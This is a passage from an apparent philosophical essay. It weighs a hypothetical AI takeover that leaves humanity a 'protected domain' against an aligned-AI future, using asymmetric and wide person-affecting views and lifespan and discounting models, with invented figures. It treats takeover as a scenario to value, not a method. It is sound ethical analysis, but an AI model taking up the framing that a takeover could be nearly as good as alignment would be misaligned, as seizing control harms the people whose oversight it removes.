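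Thomas applies the same method to the long-term future. In his example, the status quo will probably lead to a great future with 10²⁰ flourishing lives, but there is a low probability of extinction and an equal probability of a drab future, in which the same number of people have lives that are, on average, barely worth living. The present generation can make a sacrifice to replace either extinction or the drab future with a great future, and the sacrifice is the same in both cases. He assumes that the drab future contains enough bad lives for their expected total badness to exceed the present generation's sacrifice.

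All four of his theories reject the status quo and permit replacing the drab future. His soft theories also permit preventing extinction despite that tradeoff, whereas his hard theories forbid it. He thinks it would be difficult to adjust the example so that any of the four required preventing extinction. However, a variant of the narrow hard view that he tentatively rejects requires keeping the status quo. Still, he concludes in the talk that a great many views would support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives.

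Gaining the galaxies for happy humans is like preventing extinction in this example, because it adds good lives that no asymmetric view requires anyone to create. Stopping AIs from filling the galaxies with miserable minds is more like replacing the drab future. Frick argues that the asymmetry is compatible with a moral concern for humanity's long-term survival. That concern, like other reasons for wanting humanity to survive, makes little difference here because humanity also survives in the protected domain.

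### How far suffering dominates

A very hard asymmetric view can imply that almost nothing matters except suffering in the distant future. If one in a thousand of 10¹⁵ minds had a life at −10, their suffering would total 10¹³ points, more than twelve times the welfare of everyone now alive in the aligned outcome. Whether existing people got 95 percent or 50 percent of what they could have had would then hardly affect the verdict on this view.

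The conclusion does not hold in general, because only the difference between the outcomes matters. If humanity and the AIs would create equal amounts of misery, the misery cancels out, and the comparison again depends on existing people. On hard and soft views, good lives may also justify the bad ones in the same outcome. Suffering therefore dominates the comparison on these views only if one outcome contains far more of it than the other and too little happiness to justify it. AIs would meet that condition if they built minds able to suffer but had no interest in whether those minds enjoyed anything, though not if they felt nothing and built nothing that feels.

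Pummer's theory also counts the suffering in lives that are good overall. In his view, six months of suffering in a life with 60 happy years is a reason against creating that life, although he thinks the happiness is enough to justify creating it. If each of the 10¹⁵ people in the aligned future suffered for six months, the total would be 5 × 10¹⁴ years of suffering, or 62,500 years for each person alive today.

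Pummer holds that when the happiness in a life justifies its suffering, that suffering loses much or all of its force against other considerations. In his example, pressing a button saves a stranger from a broken toe and also creates a woman with 60 happy years and six months of suffering. He thinks one is required to press it, which would be hard to explain if her six months still weighed against the toe. By the same reasoning, the suffering in the good lives of the aligned future need not outweigh what existing people would gain from that future. This reasoning doesn't extend to minds that the AIs create for lives of nothing but misery, because those minds have no happiness to justify their suffering.

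These numbers would affect what people already living in the protected domain should bargain for. In total, they have 4 × 10¹⁰ fewer points than they would have had in the aligned outcome. On a very hard view, persuading the AIs not to create four billion minds at −10 would be worth as much as making up that entire loss.

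## The verdict when future people are matched across outcomes

On the narrow views considered so far, a girl born in the protected domain thirty years after the takeover has lost nothing, because without the takeover she would never have existed. But other people would have been born in the aligned outcome, with better lives than hers. On wide views, that difference counts against the domain. How much it counts depends mostly on how many people, human or not, live in each outcome.

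### Two possible children

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) describes a woman, Clare, who is deciding when to conceive. If she conceives now, her child will have a disease that does no harm until it kills them at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think Clare should wait. Yet forty good years are well worth living, and the first child could not have had eighty, because they would not exist if Clare waited. Conceiving now is therefore worse for nobody. The non-identity problem arises when an act seems wrong because of how badly a future person fares, even though that person would not exist without the act.

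Parfit tests whether Clare violates her child's rights by comparing her with Sarah, who could only have children with the same disease. Most people think it is permissible for Sarah to have a child. Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so if Clare acts wrongly, the reason must be that she could have had a different child without the disease.

Some philosophers deny that Clare acts wrongly. David Boonin grants that a choice like hers makes things go much worse, but compares it to keeping money that would have saved a distant child's life, which most people think is allowed. Parfit replies that the comparison works only if the better option imposes a significant burden. If that option is worse for no one and has no other moral flaw, he thinks it is wrong to make things go much worse by rejecting it.

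A takeover by AIs would raise the same problem for everyone conceived afterwards.

### How Meacham pairs people

Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, keeps the idea that Clare's choice is worse for her child, but changes who counts as the same child. For moral purposes, he treats a person in one outcome as the counterpart of a person in another. To assess an option, we proceed as follows:

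1. Pair everyone who already exists at the moment of choice with themselves in each other available outcome.
2. Pair as many of the remaining people as possible, one to one. Meacham calls a relation that does this "saturating".
3. If several pairings do this equally well, use one that gives the option being assessed the least harm.
4. For each person in the outcome, find the highest welfare that they or their counterparts have in any available outcome, counting 0 wherever they have no counterpart. The harm to that person is the distance between this peak and their actual welfare.
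5. Add up the harms. An option is permissible only if no other option does less harm.

If each year of life counts as one unit, Clare's short-lived child is matched with the long-lived child she would have if she waited, and has 40 fewer units. Waiting harms nobody, so she must wait.

People without a counterpart matter only if their lives are bad. Someone at 60 with no counterpart could not have been better off, while someone at −10 is ten units below the 0 they would have had by not existing. Meacham's view is therefore asymmetric as well as wide. It also limits how much population size matters. When he compares ten people at 100 with any larger number of different people at 1, only ten pairs form. Choosing the larger population leaves each of those ten 99 units worse off, so it does 990 units of harm and is wrong, whether that population contains a thousand people or a trillion.

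### The loss in the protected domain

Meacham does not discuss AI takeover, so the calculations below are not his, and their figures are invented. As before, 8 billion existing people each have a welfare of 100 in the aligned outcome and 95 in the protected domain. Suppose another 10¹⁰ people, each with a welfare of 80, are born in the domain over its history, and 10¹⁵ people, each with a welfare of 100, are born in the aligned outcome.

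Existing people are matched with themselves and lose 4 × 10¹⁰ points in total. The domain's 10¹⁰ later people are each matched with someone in the aligned future who has 20 points more, which adds 2 × 10¹¹. Only one in 100,000 of the aligned future's people has a counterpart in the domain, and the absence of the rest counts as no harm. The domain therefore does 2.4 × 10¹¹ points of harm, and the aligned outcome does none. On the total view, the loss is about 10¹⁷ points.

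Converting this into a share of value kept departs somewhat from the theory, because Meacham denies that outcomes have a morally important value that stays fixed when the options change. But harm can serve as a rough substitute. If the options also include everyone dying immediately and leaving an empty universe, that outcome does 8 × 10¹¹ units of harm, because existing people lose everything. The domain avoids 5.6 × 10¹¹ of those units, or 70 percent. The share was 95 percent when only existing people counted, and nearly all of the difference comes from people who would never have existed in the aligned outcome.

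The third step in the procedure makes this result fragile. Since the pairing must minimize the domain's harm, it matches the domain's later people with the worst-off people in the aligned future. If one in 100,000 of the aligned future's people had a welfare of 80 or less, there would be enough of them to pair with everyone born in the domain, and the loss of 2 × 10¹¹ would disappear.

Suppose those 10¹⁰ people had bad lives at −10, as in some of the earlier calculations. They would add 10¹¹ units of harm to the aligned outcome, because the assessment of that outcome uses a separate pairing, which leaves them unmatched. The domain would then do 6 × 10¹⁰ fewer units of harm than the aligned outcome and would be obligatory.

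Thomas offers a wide view without this feature. It pairs each person who exists in both outcomes with themselves, including people not yet born when the choice is made. For everyone else, he considers every way of forming as many pairs as possible and treats them as equally likely to be correct. In effect, this compares each later person in the domain with the average later person in the aligned future. If one person in 100,000 is at −10 and the rest are at 100, that average is 99.999, so the loss stays at about 2 × 10¹¹.

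Thomas gives hard and soft versions of this wide view. They differ on whether surplus good lives, those beyond the number that can be paired, can justify losses to other people. Both require the aligned outcome here, by about 2.4 × 10¹¹, because it contains the surplus good lives and everyone else also gains from it, so there are no losses to justify.

### If the outside AIs are persons

So far, the galaxies outside the domain have contained nobody who counts. Suppose instead that the AIs there are persons with good lives, each at a welfare of 50, and that they bring the domain outcome's later population to 10¹⁵. Everyone in the aligned future then has a counterpart in the domain outcome. Each AI's welfare is 50 points below their counterpart's, so the total loss is about 5 × 10¹⁶. Bad lives among the AIs would add to the harm, as on other asymmetric views.

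The loss on the total view falls to about the same figure, because the AIs supply half the welfare that humanity's descendants would have had. The table leaves out existing people's losses, which are tiny by comparison in most of these cases.

| Later population if AIs take over | Loss on Meacham's view | Loss on the total view |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ humans at 80 | 2 × 10¹¹ | about 10¹⁷ |
| The same humans plus AIs at 50, making 10¹⁵ in all | about 5 × 10¹⁶ | about 5 × 10¹⁶ |
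| The same humans plus AIs at 50, making 2 × 10¹⁵ in all | about 5 × 10¹⁶ | about zero |

Until the two populations are equal in size, each additional happy AI reduces the loss by 50 on the total view and increases it by 50 on Meacham's. After that, further AIs have no counterparts and don't change Meacham's total. On Thomas's soft version, they can still help justify the outcome, and once there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ AIs, either choice is permissible.

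It seems very odd that filling empty galaxies with happy minds could make an outcome two hundred thousand times worse. Meacham defends a smaller version of the same pattern. Outcome one has ten people at 10. Outcome two adds ten more people at 5. Outcome three has twenty people at 9. He thinks that either of the first two is permissible when they are the only options, that we ought to choose outcome three over outcome two, and that we ought to choose outcome one over outcome three. His theory agrees with these judgements. When all three options are available, outcome two does 40 units of harm, because the ten additional people could each have had 9, and outcome one does none.

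Similarly, if the only choice were between empty galaxies and galaxies full of happy AIs, both would be permissible. The AIs' lives count as harms only when the aligned outcome is also possible. Meacham accepts that adding an option can change how two others compare. He proves that anyone who keeps all of those judgements and thinks some option is always permissible must accept this too.

### Can an AI be a human's counterpart?

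If AIs cannot be counterparts of people in the aligned future, the calculation excludes them and the loss is again 2 × 10¹¹. Whether they can be counterparts therefore matters more than any of the welfare figures.

Meacham's conditions don't exclude AIs. He uses "individuals" to mean whatever beings matter morally, and he pairs as many of them as possible, regardless of species or what they are made of. He allows that further conditions could make the matches more intuitive. But a rule that pairs humans with humans where possible would not help much if it applied only to pairings that already match the most individuals. The few humans in the domain would get human partners, and the AIs would still pair with everyone left over.

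Thomas suggests that the pairing might sometimes not extend across species. Following Boonin, he considers someone who could have created a happier human but instead creates a horse, whose welfare is fairly low even if its life is good for a horse. This does not seem objectionable in the way that creating a much less happy human might. So perhaps a possible human and a possible horse are not counterparts, even though two possible humans are.

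Whether this carries over to AIs depends on why the horse seems different. One explanation is that no horse could have had a human's life, so the horse did not miss out on one. That would also excuse creating AIs that could never rise above 50, but not keeping AIs at 50 when a small design change would have taken them to 100, which looks more like Clare's choice. The aligned future might also consist largely of minds running on computers, in which case an AI outside the domain could resemble its counterpart more closely than a biological human would.

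The number of pairs also depends on whether copies of a single model count as one person or many. If all 10¹⁵ copies count separately, the domain does tens of thousands of times more harm than everyone's immediate death followed by an empty universe. If the AIs would have created the same minds after killing everyone, the share of value kept is positive but only about 0.001 percent.

### Objections to pairing strangers

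Harney (2023), in *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare*, argues that theories of this kind are only pseudo person-affecting. The girl in the domain has a worse life than a stranger would have had, but nothing is worse for her, and the stranger will never exist to miss anything. Thornley makes the related point that wide views fit badly with the principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Meacham anticipates the complaint and calls it not unreasonable, but thinks a theory that solves these problems is interesting whatever its name. This is a fair reply from someone looking for a theory that gives the right answers, but it is less useful to someone who wanted to count only existing or necessary people because nobody else could lose anything.

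Harney also objects that these theories cannot distinguish harming a particular person from creating someone less happy than another person would have been. An existing person who loses five points in the domain has a complaint that a newcomer who is five points worse off than a stranger would have been doesn't have, but Meacham's sum counts both shortfalls equally. Parfit would say that they should count equally. Someone who disagrees could give less weight to shortfalls between different people, but with 10¹⁵ AI persons this would hardly help the domain. Even at a thousandth of full weight, the AI persons' shortfalls would total 5 × 10¹³, more than sixty times everything that existing people stand to lose by dying.

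A more serious problem appears when the aligned future could go in more than one way. Meacham discusses a choice between creating nobody, creating two people with welfare levels of 5 and 10, and creating two people with welfare levels of 6 and 9. Each pair contains someone who would have been one point better off in the other, so his theory requires creating nobody.

Now suppose the aligned future could have either everyone at 100 or half its later people at 99 and half at 101. In each version, half of the 10¹⁵ people are one point worse off than their counterparts in the other, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁴ units of harm. The domain, with no AI persons outside it, does 2.4 × 10¹¹ units of harm, about two thousand times less. Meacham's theory would make the domain obligatory when all three options are available, even though it would make either version of the aligned future obligatory if the domain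 were the only alternative.

On the small case, Meacham replies that people find the verdict strange only because they carry over their judgements from two-option choices, which he has already given reason to distrust. In an online exchange, Michelle Hutchinson objected more generally that, on his theory, it is almost never fine to create happy people, because of the counterparts. Meacham answered that if every option were permitted, it would be permissible to give a child a life barely worth living when the same child could have had a great one without making anyone worse off.

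That answer shows that some people with good lives should count as harmed when their lives could easily have been better, but not that the domain should win. Thomas's method avoids both results by comparing options two at a time. It rules out an option if a chain of pairwise comparisons leads from it to another option and no chain backed by equally strong reasons leads back. The method forbids giving the child a barely good life, since the same child could have had a great one. It also permits both versions of the aligned future and forbids the domain.

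Thomas also objects that Meacham's pairings are inconsistent over time. Before the takeover, a child who will be born in the domain has a stranger as a counterpart, but once the child exists, any later choice pairs the child with themselves. Thomas's averaging avoids this because it always matches a person who exists in both outcomes with themselves. However, Thornley argues in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* that all wide views run into trouble when choices about two possible children are made separately, one after the other.

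### Parfit's wide principle

Parfit also calls his 2017 solution wide, but it needs no counterparts. He holds that causing someone to exist with a good life benefits that person. On his Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if the two outcomes benefit different people. Clare's having the short-lived child is therefore in one way worse, because that child gets a benefit of forty years and the other child would have got eighty.

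Parfit answers those who think existence cannot benefit anyone by saying that benefits can be good in themselves, without being better than some alternative. He argues that fifty years of suffering would be bad for the person who suffered, even though never existing would not have been better for that person. If creating someone can be bad for them, he sees no reason why it could not also be good for them. A defender of the asymmetry can still say that harms matter more than benefits, but Parfit thinks this could only be a difference of degree.

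Parfit submitted the paper as an unfinished draft the day before he died. It opens with a case of life extension that resembles the AI outcomes considered here. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but doing so leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. On a strict narrow principle, this outcome is no worse than if humanity had continued, because it is worse for no one. Parfit thinks it would probably be very much worse, because the longer lives would benefit those people far less than humanity's survival would benefit the many people who came after.

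People in the protected domain can still have children, but it has room for very few of them compared with the aligned future. With the figures used above and no AI persons, the aligned outcome gives people about 10¹⁷ points of benefit and the domain gives them about 1.6 × 10¹², or 0.0016 percent as much. The domain's share of total welfare is the same. We would expect this match if the Wide Principle restates the total view in person-affecting terms, as Parfit assumed when he first considered a version of it. He rejected it then because it seemed to imply that a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than many very good lives. Since the Wide Principle gives full weight to people whose existence depends on the choice, it is not a person-affecting view in the sense used for the other theories here.

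His final version differs from the total view only in that it counts the benefits to each person as well as the benefits to everyone together, so a million people at 1,000 can be better than a hundred billion at 1. This makes little difference if lives are good throughout the aligned future, because the aligned outcome is then better both in total and per person, with an average of 100 compared with about 87 in the domain.

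If the 10¹⁵ later people instead had lives at 1, the aligned outcome would give about 640 times as much benefit in total but about 1/87 as much to each person. Parfit thinks the benefits to each person matter more, but he gives no formula for weighing them against the total. Someone who agrees with him could prefer the domain in that case, though on the total view the domain would still be far worse.

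Parfit also separates the value of an outcome from what people ought to do. He finds it plausible that we ought sometimes to give smaller benefits to existing people rather than larger ones to people who would otherwise never exist, much as parents ought to save their own child rather than several strangers' children. Giving the smaller benefits would still make things go worse. So someone could accept that the domain has only a minute fraction of the value of the aligned outcome and still refuse to gamble eight billion existing lives on getting the rest.

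## Models of the lifespan existing people could lose

In most of the examples so far, each existing person has a welfare of 100 in the aligned outcome and 95 in the protected domain. Those figures are invented, but the simple argument for ranking the domain close to the aligned outcome works only if they are roughly right. Lost years of life are the easiest part of the loss to estimate.

### Where 40 and 1,400 come from

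Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence models lifespan in a way that suits this comparison, though he does not discuss the protected domain. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30. He rounds the difference to 40 years. This estimate is rough because people who have reached 30 have survived childhood and can expect to live past 73.

The larger figure comes from the death rate of young adults. In developed countries, between 0.05 and 0.08 percent of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent for life. When the yearly risk is constant, average remaining life is one divided by that risk, which here is 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. A few very long lives raise this average, so half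 of all people would die within 970 years and about 37 percent would reach 1,400.

Bostrom calls the estimate conservative because superintelligence could also prevent infections, accidents and suicides, and because uploaded minds with backup copies could last far longer. He told a reader of the forum version that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate a point.

He also models the 40 years as a constant yearly risk of death of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, but this is less realistic. By his own count, 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 percent of 8 billion. The real risk starts low and climbs steeply with age, which affects some of the results below.

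The model also gives each year of life a quality weight: q₀ before superintelligence and q₁ after it. The value of a life is its expected length multiplied by its weight. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death now (1/40) and m₁ the risk after rejuvenation (1/1,400). If launching superintelligence would kill everyone with probability x, the launch raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

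With equal weights, the limit is 97.1 percent. It rises to 98.6 percent if later years are twice as good as present ones, and to 99.7 percent if they are ten times as good. The limit is 1 minus a fraction, which is the value of an ordinary remaining life divided by the value of a long one. If a year in the domain without life extension is as good as a year of life today, that fraction is also the share of value kept in the domain.

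### What the domain without life extension keeps

The 2.9 percent calculated earlier (40 ÷ 1,400) is based on valuing every year equally, which few people do. Bostrom points out that most people would refuse a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them immediately on tails. They might still refuse if heads also came with an extra year or $10,000.

Bostrom represents this with a standard formula for diminishing returns, which values a total of x years at x^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ). The curvature parameter γ is zero for someone who values every year equally, and later years add less as it rises. Health economists who estimate how people value length of life typically get values between 0.65 and 0.85 for the exponent, 1−γ, so Bostrom uses 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35 as low, medium and high values of γ. When γ is 0.26, doubling a life multiplies its value by only 1.67, and the coin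 flip would break even only if heads multiplied someone's remaining years by about two and a half.

The domain's share is then (40 ÷ 1,400)^0.74, or about 7 percent. That is more than twice the earlier figure but still very small, because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40 and the curvature is mild. For the share to reach 90 percent, γ would have to be about 0.97, and doubling a person's remaining life would then add only 2 percent to its value. Returns may well diminish faster over centuries than over decades, and estimates from ordinary health decisions are weak evidence about the value of a ninth century of life. But a 90 percent share would require returns to diminish far faster than they do anywhere in Bostrom's range.

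Discounting makes much more difference. Bostrom considers a pure time preference, which means caring less about a year of life only because it is further away. The model already includes the risk of not living to see that year. A 3 percent discount rate has the same effect as adding 3 percentage points to the yearly risk of death. The 40 years become 1 ÷ 0.055, or 18.2 discounted years, and the 1,400 become 1 ÷ 0.0307, or 32.6, so the domain keeps 56 percent of the discounted years.

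The table also applies his other discount rates and levels of curvature. The final row shows the results if years in the aligned outcome are twice as good as years in the domain.

| How years count | Share kept without life extension | Share kept with life extension |
|---|---|---|
| Every year equal | 2.9% | 100% |
| Curvature of 0.15 | 4.9% | 100% |
| Curvature of 0.26 | 7.2% | 100% |
| Curvature of 0.35 | 9.9% | 100% |
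| 1.5% yearly discounting | 39% | 100% |
| 3% yearly discounting | 56% | 100% |
| 5% yearly discounting | 68% | 100% |
| 3% discounting and curvature of 0.26 | 65% | 100% |
| Every year equal, aligned years twice as good | 1.4% | 50% |

The discounted figures for the domain without life extension are probably too low, because assuming a constant risk of death overstates how many people die in the first few years, when discounting has little effect. If everyone lived exactly 40 more years, the share would be 72 percent at a 3 percent discount rate and 88 percent at 5 percent, which is close to "nearly as good".

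The case for this version of the domain depends heavily on discounting. At a 3 percent rate, about 95 percent of the value of the long life falls within its first century. Living forever is then worth 33.3 discounted years, only slightly more than the 32.6 for living 1,400 years. If every year counted equally, a lifespan of a million years would cut the domain's share to 0.004 percent.

A discount rate may describe how people choose, but it is a doubtful measure of how well their lives go. Someone's three-hundredth year will be as vivid when they live it as their thirtieth was, and a pleasure does not seem worth less to them because they had to wait for it.

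### Whether the AIs share medicine

In the domain with life extension, people lose no years, whatever the curvature or discount rate, so only a difference in the quality of each year can lower the share.

The two versions of the domain therefore differ greatly. If every year of life counts equally and there is a 50 percent chance that the AIs will provide the version with medicine, the share is 51 percent. It reaches 95 percent only if the chance of medicine is also about 95 percent.

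Timing matters less, provided the medicine arrives within a decade or so. If the AIs withheld it for ten years, about 620 million people would die in the meantime at the present rate of 170,000 a day, losing nearly all of the lifespan they could have had. The other 92 percent would go on to live about 1,400 years each, and the domain would keep about 92 percent of the value.

People in the protected domain might also develop the medicine themselves. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing therapies could come from less advanced AI or from ordinary medical research. One reader of his paper complained that he says such a breakthrough would change his results considerably but never estimates how likely it is. Lives in the domain would therefore stay short only if human research failed for a long time or the AIs prevented it from succeeding.

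Failing to help the sick and preventing others from helping them would lead to the same number of deaths, but they are morally different. Readers of the paper argued over whether slowing medical progress harms the sick or only denies them a benefit, and one compared a legal ban on progress to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. AIs would be failing to help if they kept an easy cure to themselves, but they would be more like the gunman if they forbade humans from looking for one. People in the domain would then have a complaint that isn't counted in a sum of years.

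The comparison also assumes that everyone in the aligned outcome gets life extension. If only 3,000 billionaires got it, as another reader imagined, average remaining life would rise by less than five hours, and people in the domain without life extension would lose almost nothing by comparison. If a tenth of humanity got it, the average would be 176 years, and people in the domain would keep 23 percent of that. An AI that served people's interests would presumably do better than either, but the share kept can be high because the aligned outcome is disappointing as easily as because the domain is good.

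### Counting only ordinary years

An earlier estimate excluded the extra centuries. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Lewis asked whether preventing extinction is worth the money if future generations don't count. He started with 7.6 billion people with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion years in all.

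Lewis then assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly across the years, and a project costing $1 billion a year that would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. One year of the project saves about 330,000 years of life in expectation. His mean estimate is $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives about $3,000, but the mean is higher because it averages over uncertain inputs, and unfavourable values raise the cost a great deal. He concluded that the project compares poorly with the best global health charities but well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries.

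If each of those 7.6 billion people would otherwise live another 1,400 years, they would lose 43 times as many years to extinction as Lewis estimates, and the same project would save a year of life for about $210. Lewis mentions that some survivors might have extremely long and happy lives, but he leaves this out of his estimate.

His narrower count was reasonable for his purpose, because he only needed to show that extinction would be very bad for people now alive. It would be misleading if applied to the protected domain, because people in the domain without life extension still get all of their ordinary years, and they lose nothing on a count that includes only those years.

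### What makes the lost centuries bad

Both estimates use the deprivation account, on which a death is bad for someone to the extent that they would otherwise have had more good life. How bad it is therefore depends on what would have happened instead. A man who dies at 85 in the domain has had a long life compared with his grandparents, but he has lost more than a thousand years compared with the aligned outcome. Thomas Nagel, who gave a well-known defence of the deprivation account in his 1970 essay *Death*, argued that living longer could be good even though it is normal for human life to be limited.

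Lewis notes that people who reject the deprivation account may give less weight to early death. An Epicurean, for instance, holds that death cannot be bad for the person who dies, because that person no longer exists. This view would remove the objection to dying at 85 in the domain, but it would also mean that nobody loses anything if everyone dies tomorrow. An Epicurean therefore has little reason to prefer the domain to immediate death for the sake of existing people.

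The philosopher Jeff McMahan offers a more moderate alternative in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). On his view, the badness of a death depends on the good life lost and on how closely the person who dies is connected, through things like memory, character and plans, to the later self who would have enjoyed it. He calls an interest weighted by this connection a time-relative interest. The view explains why a 20-year-old's death can seem worse than that of a newborn, who loses more years but has hardly any connection to the adult they would have become.

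Over 1,400 years a person might change almost beyond recognition, so discounting for weaker connections could shrink the loss considerably. McMahan gives no rate at which connections fade, but suppose they halve every century. If each year counts in proportion to the strength of its connection to the present, the long life is worth 131 years and the ordinary one 31, so the domain without life extension keeps 24 percent of the long life's value. If connections halve every 25 years, it keeps 54 percent.

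These calculations measure connections from the moment of the takeover, whereas McMahan's account measures them from the moment of death. A woman who dies after 40 years in the domain is as closely connected to the self she would have been a year later as anyone else is to theirs. Rejuvenation would have given her that year and many more. If connections halve every century, she loses the same 131 years by dying then as she would have lost by dying on the day of the takeover. The 40 good years in between are a real gain, but the delay doesn't make the loss at her death any smaller. The same reply applies to discounting.

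The loss is also smaller on the "full cup" view that Bostrom describes, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond that. On this view, most people in the domain without life extension would lose little by not living longer. The main exceptions are people who would die young and whom aligned AI could have saved.

Bostrom distinguishes this from the "fair innings" view in bioethics, which is mostly about fairness between people. On that view, people who would otherwise die young should get priority in healthcare because they would miss out on a normal lifespan. If 500 years became normal, a fair innings would presumably lengthen to match. In the domain without life extension, nearly everyone gets a normal human lifespan, so the fair innings view gives little reason to object, unless the standard is set by the long lives people could have had in the aligned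 outcome.

He replies that the full cup view confuses age with the problems that usually accompany it. Old people today often face several illnesses at once, along with pain, loneliness and a loss of independence, so more years like that understandably have limited appeal. A 70-year-old restored to youthful health, whose friends and family also expected to live for a long time, would have no obvious reason to stop valuing another year.

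He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and the relatives and others who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to trade even less time. This is good evidence against a cup that fills at 70. It is much weaker evidence about whether people would still want more life at 700, which surveys about very long lives address more directly.

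Bernard Williams argued in an essay on the opera *The Makropulos Case* that a life without end would eventually become unbearably tedious. His example is a woman who has been 42 for three hundred years and is bored with everything. If she is typical, and nobody gets anything out of life after another 300 years, then with Bostrom's death rate people in the aligned outcome would have an average of 270 worthwhile years each. The domain without life extension would still keep only 15 percent of that. A limit on worthwhile life would close most of this gap only if it were close to the lifespan people already have.

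### Who loses most

Remaining lifespans vary widely around the 40-year average. The table uses illustrative remaining lifespans to compare three people in the domain without life extension, and assumes that each would have about 1,400 years in the aligned outcome.

| Person | Years left in the domain | Share, every year equal | Share, curvature of 0.26 | Share, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
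| Healthy 20-year-old | 60 | 4.3% | 9.7% | 85% |
| 80-year-old | 8 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 22% |
| Terminally ill patient | 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

If every year counts equally, all three people lose between 1,340 and 1,400 years. If later years are discounted, the young person loses little, but the other two still lose most of what they could have had. A healthy 20-year-old who cares mainly about the next few decades could reasonably consider this domain nearly as good as the aligned outcome, but a dying patient could not under any of these assumptions.

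People in poor countries also lose slightly more on average. Bostrom notes that their younger age does not fully make up for their shorter life expectancy, which at birth can be more than 25 years below that of the richest countries.

Bostrom argues against discounting the 80-year-old's claim just because she has already had a long life. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition, which will kill each of them at 30, and there is one dose of a therapy that would let either live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time. He thinks it is better to compare total lifespans, which are equal in this case.

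By that standard, priority in rich countries would tend to go to people around 80, since the young can expect decades of medical progress. In the domain without life extension, however, there is no such progress. An 80-year-old there will probably die at 88 and a newborn at about 73, so the young are slightly worse off over their whole lives. The 15-year difference is tiny compared with the 1,400 years that both could have had.

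Modest medical help from the AIs would distribute benefits differently from a cure for ageing. According to *Can AI Do Formal Demography?* (2026), a treatment that removes a fixed share of a person's current risk of death, but leaves later risks unchanged, saves the most years per person when given to the oldest. They have fewer years left to save, but their much higher risk of dying more than makes up for this. The paper excludes treatments with lasting effects, such as organ transplants, so its result would not cover rejuvenation. A one-off gift of better emergency care would therefore mostly help the old, whereas a cure for ageing would give everyone a similar number of years in total.

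### Objections to counting lives this way

If the share is as low as 2.9 percent, even a 97 percent risk that everyone dies is worth taking for a chance at the aligned outcome. Many readers of Bostrom's paper found gambles like this monstrous.

One reader restated the gamble as a certain outcome. The paper allows the probability of doom to be read as the fraction of people who die, so by the same arithmetic it would be acceptable to kill 97 percent of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years each. Existing people would have the same total years of life if 229 million of them had 1,400 years each as if 8 billion had 40. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that it would leave the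 survivors and the victims with radically unequal lives.

These replies seem right, but they imply that something besides total years matters. Curvature partly supports them, since spreading years evenly produces more value when each additional year is worth less. With a γ of 0.26, the 229 million long lives would be worth about 40 percent as much as the 8 billion short ones. But curvature has no effect on the choice between a 7 percent chance that everyone lives 1,400 years and a certainty that 7 percent of people do. Someone who objects only to the second must care about inequality or about killing as such.

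Haggstrom also objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom counts people's well-being but largely ignores their other preferences, and that he never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Consent affects who may choose between the outcomes, and a generation could be entitled to refuse a gamble even if taking it would be better for its members.

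The complaint about preferences does affect the values. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, commented that existing people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and even want to live in a world they understand. The protected domain keeps the world from ending and largely satisfies the wish for children to have happy lives, while everyone's immediate death satisfies none of these wishes, so including them raises the domain's share. If each person valued the survival of their family and of humanity as much as 100 years of their own life, the domain without life extension would score 140 against 1,500, or 9 percent. If they valued it as much as 1,000 years, the share would be 43 percent. Some people also want humanity to have the galaxies, and including that wish would lower the share.

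Oliver Habryka, another critic in the same discussion, thinks that if every past generation had reasoned like this, they would have gambled everything on extremely tenuous chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago.

Taken literally, this overstates what the model implies. Even if every year of life counts equally, the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 2.9 percent, and no alchemist's elixir had a chance close to that. But under the model, a generation with a real 10 percent chance would have had to accept a 90 percent risk of extinction. If people had taken that bet in 1800 and lost, nobody alive today would exist, and on a view that counts only existing people, that would not have been a reason against the bet.

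The objection also applies inside the domain. Suppose the people there live comfortable lives of ordinary length, and someone proposes a revolt against the AIs that has a 5 percent chance of achieving the aligned outcome and will otherwise get everyone killed. If every year of life counts equally, they should revolt. If they don't, their children will face the same choice, and the same calculation will favour revolt. With a curvature of 0.26, a 5 percent chance is no longer enough to justify the revolt, but a 10 percent chance would be.

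Bostrom answers that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting stance as the whole truth about ethics. He sees it as one component of a more plausible view, like one party in a parliament, and thinks it useful to work out what each party wants before asking how they should compromise. Habryka doubts that the stance should be included even as one component. But he objects mainly to leaving out future people, and that objection has much less force against the estimate that someone who dies at 80 in a world where AI leaves existing humans flourishing has lost most of the life they could have had.

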